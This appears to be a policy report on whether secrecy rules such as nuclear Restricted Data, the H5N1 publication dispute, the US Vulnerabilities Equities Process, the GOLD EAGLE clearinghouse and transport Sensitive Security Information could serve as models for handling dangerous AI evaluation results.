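The Atomic Energy Act has a much stricter category called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except where the government has removed information from the category. No official has to classify the information first. If a physicist works out a new bomb design alone at home, the design is Restricted Data immediately, which is why lawyers call such information "born secret".

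The best-known test of this rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews. The magazine sent part of the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

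In March, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He doubted that the article would let someone build a bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a country build one sooner. He reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would restrict its freedom of speech, while a wrong decision against the government might contribute to nuclear war.

The information became public before an appeals court could rule. During the case, a researcher helping the defence found a report with sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of a government library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.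 It therefore remains unclear whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to information that private people work out for themselves.

### Whether AI test results could be born secret

Congress could create a similar category for dangerous AI test results, to fill the gap that the classification rules leave for a developer's own results. If a model found a working attack on a power station, its developer would have to protect that information immediately, even if no official knew the attack existed.

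But the category would be very hard to define. Few people do original work on hydrogen bombs, and almost none do it by accident. By contrast, thousands of people use AI models to look for software flaws, and many of these models are free to download. Suppose a student asks one to check a popular program, and the model finds a serious flaw. If the finding were born secret, the student might commit a crime by emailing the program's maintainer, the person best able to fix the flaw. An exception for reports to maintainers would help, but the student would also need to be allowed to tell hospitals and banks that use the program.

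Another problem is that information stays Restricted Data until the government removes it from the category, with no automatic end date. That may suit a bomb design that remains useful for decades, but a flaw stops being dangerous once users have installed a patch, and a model's score may be unremarkable within a year. Rediscovery would also be more common than in the *Progressive* case, because several companies, some outside the United States, are building models with similar abilities. American developers would have to keep quiet about a capability that a Chinese competitor could freely describe.

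A court would probably be more sceptical too. Judge Warren relied on the possibility of nuclear war to justify an order against publication, a kind of order American courts almost never grant. The government would struggle to make the same argument about a success rate on a simulated network. It would have a better case for temporarily blocking publication of working code for attacking a dam or a hospital.

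Restricted Data is therefore a poor model for AI test results in general. Safeguards Information is a more promising one, because Congress could define a narrow set of details, protect them even when they are privately held, and let people see them without a full clearance. The category might include working attacks on critical infrastructure and tasks from tests still in use. It should not include verdicts or general descriptions of thresholds.

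### Where the comparison with nuclear plants fails

The NRC can inspect every plant because there are only a few dozen sites and none can move. An AI model can run in many places at once, and a thief can copy it. There are still more nuclear plants than leading AI developers, so it is easier to hide a plant's identity in an annual total. If a regulator announced that two of the six companies that signed the White House Accord had failed a test, readers would start guessing which two, and might be right.

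Nuclear security also changes slowly enough for public rulemaking. The NRC revised the design basis threat in 1994 and 2007, and issued the secret orders in between. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years, the time between inspections of the same nuclear plant. An AI regulator could still publish a general threshold and ask for comments, but it would have to define the threshold by what a model can do to real systems, and update the secret tasks much more often than the threshold's wording.

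A plant owner must know the full design basis threat to defend against it, and the NRC wants the plant to exceed the standard. But an AI developer has a motive to aim just below the threshold. This difference makes the nuclear arrangement harder to copy in full, but it does not affect the case for publishing a general description.

A commercial nuclear plant in the United States needs a licence to operate. The NRC can demand access, require repairs and order a plant to shut down, and local residents can request a hearing during the licensing process. By contrast, review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so a challenger who wanted to examine the NSA's secret evidence would have no licensing case to join.

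## The 2011–2012 dispute over publishing bird flu research

In late 2011, American health officials tried to restrict two papers on H5N1 bird flu. They had nothing comparable to the legal category, background checks and protective orders that the NRC already had when outsiders asked to see nuclear security plans. Teams led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each made a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. A version that spread easily between people could cause a pandemic.

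### The advice to withhold the methods

Fouchier announced his result at a conference before publishing it, and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to the British journal *Nature*. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) reports that White House security staff raised concerns about the manuscripts, which led the Department of Health and Human Services to consult the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a board of outside experts. Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member of the board.

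*One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 voting members recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Researchers who needed the details would get them separately. The health department endorsed the advice but could not impose it because it had no authority over either journal.

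The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the announcement, in which officials said they were working on secure access for people with a legitimate need. The channel for this access did not yet exist when Anthony Fauci, head of the government institute that had funded both teams, told reporters that researchers with appropriate credentials would receive the details.

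Both journals held the papers back, but *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for an international discussion, but the pause lasted a year.

### The arguments over withholding

Members of the board defended their advice in *Science* that month. They judged the potential harm unusually large, since a hostile group or government might use the methods to make a similar virus. They thought publishing the findings without the methods would preserve most of the benefit, because governments would still learn that H5N1 could adapt to mammals and could prepare for it. They acknowledged that their recommendation was unprecedented in the life sciences.

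Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, replied that the point of a scientific paper is to let others repeat the work, so a paper without its methods made no sense (Zimmer, in *Should the new flu stay secret, or does secrecy kill*). Other supporters of full publication wanted laboratories that monitor wild viruses to know which changes to look for. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, thought the researchers should never have done the experiments.

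The board could answer Racaniello's objection only if selective access worked, meaning that the monitoring laboratories could get the methods privately. Leaving the methods out of the journals would then do little harm to public health. Otherwise, the board's advice would keep the methods from the people best placed to use them well.

### The reversal

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to look for a practical solution. Under tight security, they read the full and shortened versions of both papers. They preferred full publication and agreed that selective access was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the results. Before publication, they wanted a plan for explaining the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. Some of the participants had been directly involved in the research,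 so the group was not neutral about its risks, but its practical objections to selective access were sound.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, new unpublished data on the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement.

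| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse it soon? | Not as written, because the altered virus did not appear to be both highly dangerous and airborne | Yes, because the altered virus appeared to be airborne and as dangerous as the original |
| Would it help public health? | It could improve the monitoring of wild viruses and the choice of vaccines | Probably not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing monitoring was too slow |
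| What about other countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation against pandemics | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive quickly |

All 18 members who voted had access to the same manuscript and the same briefing, yet they disagreed about what the virus could do. An AI regulator should expect cleared experts to disagree in similar ways, even when it shows them everything.

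New information explains part of the reversal. The revised paper clarified that the ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that officials had also found they "couldn't make redaction work". The board never said how much each factor mattered. A member who still favoured selective access in March had to choose between publishing the methods and withholding them from everyone, so the vote does not show that the December advice was wrong about the danger.

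CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012) reports that Michael Osterholm, another board member, attacked the agenda and the list of speakers in a letter to the official who ran the meeting. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded the research and oversaw the board, denied steering the decision. Ehrlich later proposed an independent commission with its own staff and budget, in which the agency that funded a project would have only a limited part in discussing it. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest over the AI models it assesses.

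The government accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why selective access failed

The Geneva participants had asked who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, how it would send the material securely and whether the recipients could keep it confidential. By late March the government still had no answers. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that officials told the board they were still looking for a mechanism. Berns said no agency was willing to take on the job.

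Leaks were a particular problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* pointed out in 2013 that scientists share early results at seminars and conferences, and that nobody had decided how to punish a recipient who passed the details on. Some of the Geneva participants also thought specialists could work out the missing parts, because both teams had used familiar techniques. Secrecy might still have delayed less skilled people, but the government would have had to run a complicated system for a fairly modest gain.

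American law made a compromise between full publication and secrecy even harder. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should restrict fundamental research only by classifying it. Classification was impractical because the teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. The United States also had no power to classify Dutch research that it did not own or control.

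Having an agency store the full papers and handle requests for access would also have created a difficulty under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), because anyone could have requested the papers. The exemption for classified information would not have applied. It was doubtful that the exemption for commercial information would have, because the appeals court in Washington had held in 1974 that a noncommercial scientist's research design is not commercial information.

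Export controls made it hard to share the details with the people who most needed them. American rules exempt fundamental research only if scientists can publish and share it freely. A result that the government restricts for security reasons can lose this exemption, and a researcher may then need a licence to discuss it with a foreign colleague, even inside the United States. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* concludes that these controls would have kept the H5N1 information from international public health partners. Many of the laboratories that could use it were in countries where the virus was circulating. Those countries also supplied virus samples and expected to share in the benefits of the research, so they might have stopped sending samples if the United States withheld the results.

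The Congressional Research Service thought the government might overcome these obstacles with enough money, and noted that the government already vetted researchers who wanted to handle dangerous pathogens. The government could have adapted that system to vet readers. But officials could hardly have written the rules, found an agency to administer them and negotiated with other countries while two finished papers waited at the journals.

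### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*. European export rules cover technical information about certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. Fouchier thought this was censorship, but he applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court, relying on exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that the research had a practical aim and that the paper went beyond what other scientists had published. An appeal court in Amsterdam set aside the judgment in July 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such a paper needs a licence.

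The government approved publication within weeks, but the case left researchers without a clear rule. A licensing office could in principle provide a form of selective access by allowing exports only to named recipients. But its staff would need help judging which foreign laboratories had a good reason to see the methods, and researchers would need to know before they started whether the licensing rules applied to them.

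### American policy since 2012

On the first day of the board's March meeting, the White House issued a policy meant to identify risky projects earlier. Agencies that fund research had to check their projects for seven types of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins, and agree on precautions with the researchers. If precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work or stop funding it. NIH reviewed 785 projects and found ten that fell under the policy, seven of them on influenza.

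Early review of ten projects need not overwhelm an agency, but it cannot identify every dangerous result in advance. In 2001, scientists working on pest control unexpectedly found a change to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, that made a vaccine against mousepox ineffective in mice. The 2012 policy might have missed that project because mousepox was not on its list. In 2017 the National Academies' *Policies governing dual use research in the life sciences are fragmented* reported that the policy's scope was too narrow to cover biosecurity concerns across the life sciences.

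The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It combined the separate rules on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and it covered more pathogens. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The revised or replacement policy was also supposed to create a public source of information about such research, with protection for national security and intellectual property. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, leaving universities with the 2024 policy.

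None of these policies created the channel that both sides of the board had called for in March 2012. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* still recommends both criteria for redacting or delaying dangerous details and secure platforms that give vetted researchers access to those details and record who has seen what.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

An AI regulator needs a working channel for giving selected people access to results before a test produces a dangerous one. The government took about four months to move from advising selective access for the flu papers to accepting full publication. AISI estimates that open-weight models could match a closed model's cyber capability in little more time than that. A regulator that took about four months to design a channel could therefore lose most or all of the time in which secrecy helps defenders.

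The failure would probably be different in AI. Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, and when selective access failed, the journals printed everything. But a developer or an intelligence agency that finds a dangerous capability may prefer to say nothing. Without a channel for sharing the finding selectively, the power companies and hospitals that need a warning might not get one.

Withholding information under FOIA would be easier for AI evaluations, because a company's confidential test results are much more likely than a university scientist's methods to fall under the commercial exemption. Export controls could cause just as much difficulty, as they did for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026. A regulator that expects to warn foreign network operators should therefore arrange the necessary licences, or a general exemption, before it has a warning to send.

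NSABB also suggested criteria that an AI regulator could adapt. It thought restricted release might be appropriate where the possible harm was severe and could come soon, countermeasures were inadequate, and misuse required little extra information or skill. It also said scientists might delay publishing a finding until countermeasures were widely available. For a software flaw, the countermeasure is a patch from the manufacturer, which often takes much less time to produce than a vaccine.

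The regulator should also name the organisation that will hold the details, set the conditions for access and decide how it will punish leaks. It could then test the channel with a harmless result. If a hospital's security officer could not get through the checks in time to act on a practice warning, the regulator could fix the procedure before sending a real warning.

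## How US agencies decide whether to disclose software vulnerabilities

Since 2010, the US government has had a written procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose secret software flaws. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the software's maker submits it to a group of officials, who decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for a while. Agencies want to keep some flaws secret so they can use them to spy on foreign targets, support military operations or investigate crimes. "Equities" is the government's word for the competing interests in disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret.

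An AI model can find flaws of this kind. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have used Anthropic's Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses. If such a search finds a flaw in software that hospitals and banks also use, the NSA has to decide whether to help them fix it or use it against foreign targets that run the same software.

### The 2017 charter

The procedure was secret at first. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it under FOIA in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy the next year. The White House published an unclassified charter on 15 November 2017. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, attributes the release partly to allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government withheld. Dark Reading (2017) also cites the Shadow Brokers group's leak of NSA hacking tools.

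Under the charter, agencies should tell the software's maker about a flaw unless they have "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An Equities Review Board decides, with members from ten agencies: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense. It is also the board's secretariat, which receives and circulates submissions and keeps the records.

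An annex lists the factors the board should consider, but not how much weight to give each one. The defensive factors are how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The board should also consider what the agencies could gain by exploiting the flaw, whether they could get the same benefit another way, and whether disclosure would reveal their methods. Another factor is how companies and foreign partners would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw.

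| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| An agency submits a new flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| The NSA, as secretariat, notifies the other agencies | One business day |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | Five business days |
| If they disagree, their specialists try to reach a consensus | Seven business days |
| The board decides, by a vote if necessary | No fixed limit, but it meets monthly |
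| After a decision to disclose, the submitting agency tells the maker | Seven business days, when possible |
| After a decision to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it | Every year |

An agency that disagrees with the board can take the dispute to the National Security Council. The board has options between disclosure and secrecy. It can tell selected organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, warn allied governments through classified channels, or limit how US agencies use the flaw. An AI regulator could use the same options when a patch isn't ready but a power company needs to take a vulnerable system offline.

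The charter has two important exceptions. Agencies do not need the board's review for flaws that they find through security research or while responding to an attack, and that they intend to disclose quickly. This saves time when nobody wants to keep the flaw secret. The second exception is less reassuring because an agreement with a private company or a foreign government may limit what US agencies can disclose.

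A contract had already kept one flaw out of the process. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino mass shooting, then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details. The charter's exception could also affect AI testing. If the nondisclosure terms under Executive Order 14409 cover everything a model produces in a test, they could restrict what the NSA may tell the maker of an unrelated program in which the model found a flaw. A developer would have little reason to insist on such broad terms, but the terms are secret, so outsiders can't check. The government could avoid the problem by excluding flaws in other companies' software from the confidentiality terms.

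### How many flaws the government discloses

In 2019 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to report on the process every year. The intelligence committees receive the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review and the number they disclosed. The public gets only the number disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched.

The first public count covers fiscal 2023, when the agencies disclosed 39 flaws. They had first reviewed ten of these in an earlier year, which suggests that officials sometimes reverse a decision to keep a flaw secret. But the report doesn't give how many flaws they still held, so readers cannot tell whether the agencies disclosed nearly all the flaws they reviewed or only a small fraction.

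Older evidence suggests that US agencies disclose most of the software vulnerabilities they know of. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States, though this claim is hard to check. In a talk reported by Fortune (2016), the academic Jason Healey estimated from interviews, public documents and budget information that the agency was holding only dozens of exploitable flaws.

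A high disclosure rate can also mislead. An agency could disclose 99 minor flaws and keep one that affects most of the world's office computers. Publishing the number of flaws kept in each broad category of severity would be more informative. It might give a rival state some idea of the size of the American stockpile, but it wouldn't help anyone find the flaws.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows' file-sharing software. It let an attacker run code on a vulnerable machine without a password or tricking the user into clicking anything. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Some of them had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft.

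The Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft once it feared that EternalBlue was among them, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments.

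A second destructive program, NotPetya, spread in June, partly through the same flaw. The security company Flashpoint (2017) linked the charter's publication that November to the pressure these attacks put on the government to balance openness with security.

The NSA was using EternalBlue before the charter existed, so the case does not show that the charter's rules fail. An earlier version of the process did exist, but the government has not explained whether or how officials applied it to the flaw EternalBlue exploited.

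Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, and most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which the patch covered. Earlier disclosure by the NSA would have given slower organisations years instead of two months to install the patch, and Microsoft could have fixed the flaw before thieves had a working tool for exploiting it. It would not have protected people who never install updates. The NSA's secrecy was therefore one cause of the damage, along with poor patching and the attackers' decisions.

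### When the agency judging a danger can also use it

EternalBlue shows why an agency's own use for a flaw can distort its judgement. The NSA received the intelligence, while hospitals and companies suffered most of the harm when the tool leaked. This could affect the decision even if NSA staff acted in good faith, because they saw every day what they were learning from the flaw, whereas the harm from a leak was uncertain and would fall on other people.

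The agencies reply that keeping some flaws secret also protects the public. When Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, published the charter, he said that some flaws help the government find "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). For example, the NSA might use a flaw to enter a foreign military's network and discover a planned attack on American power stations. If the NSA tells the software's maker about the flaw, the foreign military can also install the patch, and the NSA could lose its access.

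This is a good argument against disclosing every flaw immediately, but it doesn't show that the NSA should have so much influence over which ones to keep secret. Joyce had led the NSA's main hacking unit. He understood how useful the flaws were to intelligence agencies, but people who defend hospital networks might have weighed the risks differently.

The argument for keeping a flaw also depends on nobody else finding it. In 2017, RAND Corporation researchers used data on about 200 exploits to estimate that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw kept for five years would have about a 25% chance of rediscovery. If AI tools raised the annual rate to a hypothetical 30%, the five-year chance would be about 83%. Agencies would then have fewer years to use a secret flaw, and the public would be at greater risk while they kept it.

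AI can also make a flaw more dangerous after the board has reviewed it. In October 2026, Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that allowed remote code execution (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*). The board reconsiders a retained flaw only once a year, which seems too slow if a new model can suddenly make the flaw more severe. The board could instead retest retained flaws whenever a much more capable model appears.

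The board gives departments without a spying mission more say than they have under Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA Director designate covered models after consulting others. Commerce or Energy can object to keeping a flaw secret, force a discussion, and vote. But as secretariat, the NSA has influence over what the other members know, and nobody outside the government sits on the board.

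In May 2017, days after WannaCry, members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the process into law and made the Secretary of Homeland Security chair of the board. The bill did not pass. A civilian chair would have reduced the NSA's influence, but the Secretary would still have needed NSA experts to explain what a flaw could do.

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with access to secret material, oversees a similar process at GCHQ. A cleared outsider like this could also check whether the NSA sets its AI threshold honestly, but would need technical advisers, because an agency can follow fair procedures and still misjudge a flaw.

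### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that the government finds. Companies using AI to examine their own systems now find far more, and several may work on fixing the same flaw. Executive Order 14409 therefore created a clearinghouse to coordinate this work, which the White House (2026) launched as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Department of War, and infrastructure companies and open-source software groups take part voluntarily.

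Suppose a power company uses an AI model to scan an open-source program and finds what looks like a serious flaw. It reports the flaw to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Staff check whether anyone has already reported the flaw and whether it is real. A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent it is and works on a fix, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the clearinghouse also looks for flaws itself, using closed models including Mythos.

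The last step is to tell the other organisations that use the program. In July the clearinghouse was already receiving and checking reports, but officials were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. This is difficult because every additional recipient might leak the flaw, and many users need a warning before the patch is ready. A central collection of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for thieves, as the NSA's tools were.

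SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the administration had also not explained how it would protect sensitive data or how the clearinghouse would work with CISA's existing programmes. It adds that GOLD EAGLE mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. The law firm McDonald Hopkins' note *Gold Eagle Initiative* says that the system was not open to the public and that it was unclear who would eventually be able to use it.

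Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises about GOLD EAGLE overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. It is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which an AI system will sort on arrival. Gazlay's remarks suggest that help with setting priorities would be valuable. He said security teams can safely ignore most flaws, so he wants evidence that attackers could exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act.

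The AI system could also mark a dangerous report as minor, and the report may then wait behind thousands of others while attackers find the same flaw. The clearinghouse could have people check a random sample of the reports marked minor and publish the error rate without revealing anything about individual flaws.

GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says the programme's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. The executive order had the Treasury consult the NSA in setting it up, so a company might fear that NSA hackers will use its report before a patch is available. The charter does not clearly settle whether they could, because reports that companies send in for quick repair would probably not go to the Equities Review Board.

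### The law that protects companies' reports

GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies when they share "cyber threat indicators", including descriptions of software vulnerabilities, with the government or each other. Inside Privacy reports that the shared information is exempt from FOIA, companies' liability is limited, and sharing does not waive legal privileges. The act also provides an antitrust exemption, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).

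The FOIA exemption gives agencies no discretion to release the shared information. This makes sense while a flaw is unpatched but less sense five years after the patch. The details may still become public, because the exemption doesn't stop the company from publishing its own report. But nobody can use FOIA to find out how quickly the government acted on them.

Under the liability shield, nobody can sue a company merely for sharing the information in accordance with the act. Reports to the federal government generally have to go through a process that Homeland Security runs to qualify. The Treasury manages GOLD EAGLE, so a careful company would want written confirmation that the GOLD EAGLE platform qualifies.

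The act also limits the government's use of the information to purposes such as protecting computer systems, responding to threats of death or serious harm, and investigating certain crimes. It does not list breaking into foreign networks to gather intelligence, so on a plain reading the NSA may not use a company's report for that purpose. But Homeland Security shares the reports with other agencies, including the Department of War, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. The White House could give companies a clearer promise, without revealing any flaw, by stating publicly that agencies will not exploit flaws reported through GOLD EAGLE.

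The act covers AI test results less clearly than it covers vulnerabilities. For example, a developer that reports only that its model took over a test network in 8 of 10 runs is describing a capability, which the act may not cover. The developer would then have to rely on FOIA's commercial exemption to keep the result confidential.

### Repeated short extensions

Congress has extended the act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* reports that the extension was part of a temporary funding bill, which passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. As of 23 November, the act was still due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

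The first lapse began on 1 October 2025, when the federal government shut down. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reported that Homeland Security would keep its sharing platform running, but companies no longer had the act's legal protection for new reports. Congress later revived the act, let it lapse again for a few days at the end of January 2026, and renewed it retroactively in February.

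A White House official told reporters in July that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that industry groups used the same argument to press for renewal. Both had a reason to stress the danger, and the earlier lapses seem to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of companies that share threat information, said he hadn't seen "too much change", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Even when the act lapses, it continues to protect information that companies shared beforehand.

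But Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. This matters more for GOLD EAGLE than for an established network, because a new clearinghouse has to persuade companies to join. A company's lawyers may advise it to wait if they don't know whether next month's reports will have the same protection.

Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked it. He wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the act to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give Congress time to update the act for AI. He thinks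 the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share, but wants new ones for threats such as distillation attacks.

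## Aviation and infrastructure information that is restricted but not classified

The United States has two older systems for restricting security information that, unlike the cyber information-sharing act, Congress does not have to keep extending. Sensitive Security Information (SSI) covers transport, mainly aviation. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) covers what companies voluntarily tell the government about power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Like the Safeguards Information that protects nuclear plants, both are restricted but unclassified, so an agency can share them with people who have no security clearance. An AI regulator that wanted to warn a regional hospital about a dangerous finding would need a similar category.

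### What counts as SSI

Congress first let aviation officials restrict this kind of information in 1974, after a series of hijackings. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, took over most of this work after the attacks of 11 September 2001. TSA's *49 CFR 1520* defines sensitive security information (SSI) as information from security activities whose disclosure would invade someone's privacy, reveal trade secrets or other confidential information, or be "detrimental to the security of transportation". It lists 16 categories, several of which resemble parts of an AI evaluation.

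| SSI category | Nearest equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Test objects and test procedures for detection equipment | Test tasks |
| Screeners' test scores and performance data from screening equipment | Scores |
| Vulnerability assessments that federal transport or security officials order, fund or will receive | New vulnerabilities |
| Trade secrets that a company gives these officials | The developer's elicitation software |
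| Results of security research that these officials fund or approve | Potentially the whole report |

The last category lets the TSA restrict anything else that meets the general definition. An AI law should not copy this list, because the list restricts a test's scores as well as its procedures. Under such a law, the public would not learn how the regulator tested a model or how well the model did.

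Information in a listed category is normally SSI from the start, without an official's decision. Airports, airlines, port operators and their contractors must mark it, and anyone bound by the rules who receives an unmarked record must add the marking. The TSA can override their decisions, but in practice many private employees decide what to restrict. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Bill Requires Release of Sensitive Security Information*, the TSA once could not estimate how many documents were SSI or how many people could designate them.

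People may receive Sensitive Security Information (SSI) if they need it for transport security work or to give legal advice about the security rules. The TSA can require a background check. Recipients may keep the documents in a locked desk. Those who leak them face civil penalties, or discipline if they work for the government, but the rules do not provide for criminal prosecution. These protections are adequate for a warning that thousands of people must read, but too weak for the details of a working attack on the power grid.

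The TSA can also show SSI to selected outsiders without this counting as a public release under FOIA. Protect Democracy argues that the White House cannot withhold a framework it has shown to companies, but that argument would therefore be much weaker if the framework were SSI.

### When the secrecy ends

Some restrictions on sensitive security information (SSI) expire automatically. When TSA inspectors find a security violation, the agency withholds the airport's name and a description of the violation for 12 months, then releases them. It never releases the exact gate or other location. The rule eventually lets people judge an airport without revealing a detail that would mainly help an attacker.

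A 2006 law, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006), lets anyone request sensitive security information (SSI) that is at least three years old. The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, must release it unless it is still current, another law exempts it, or the department gives a "rational reason" in writing for keeping it secret. The legislators who negotiated the final text expected such a reason to describe a specific risk. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the White House had strongly opposed the House version, arguing that it would jeopardise the SSI programme.

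The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Transportation Security Administration's Processes for Designating and Releasing Sensitive Security Information* (2007) counts 490 requests to review records in the year to January 2007. Government bodies made 62% of them, FOIA requesters 30%, and people involved in litigation 8%. The TSA told the auditors that it released all three-year-old information that no longer needed protection. That claim is nearly circular, and GAO does not report how often the TSA refused.

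### The ban on hiding embarrassment

In August 2008 an explosion at a Bayer CropScience chemical plant in West Virginia killed two workers. The plant stands on a river, so maritime security law covered its security plans, and Bayer tried to use the Sensitive Security Information (SSI) designation to withhold information from the public. Its chief executive later told a House subcommittee that one reason was to avoid a debate about the plant's large above-ground stores of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical. The Senate Commerce Committee's *American Communities' Right to Public Information Act* (2010) describes how this led Congress to change the law.

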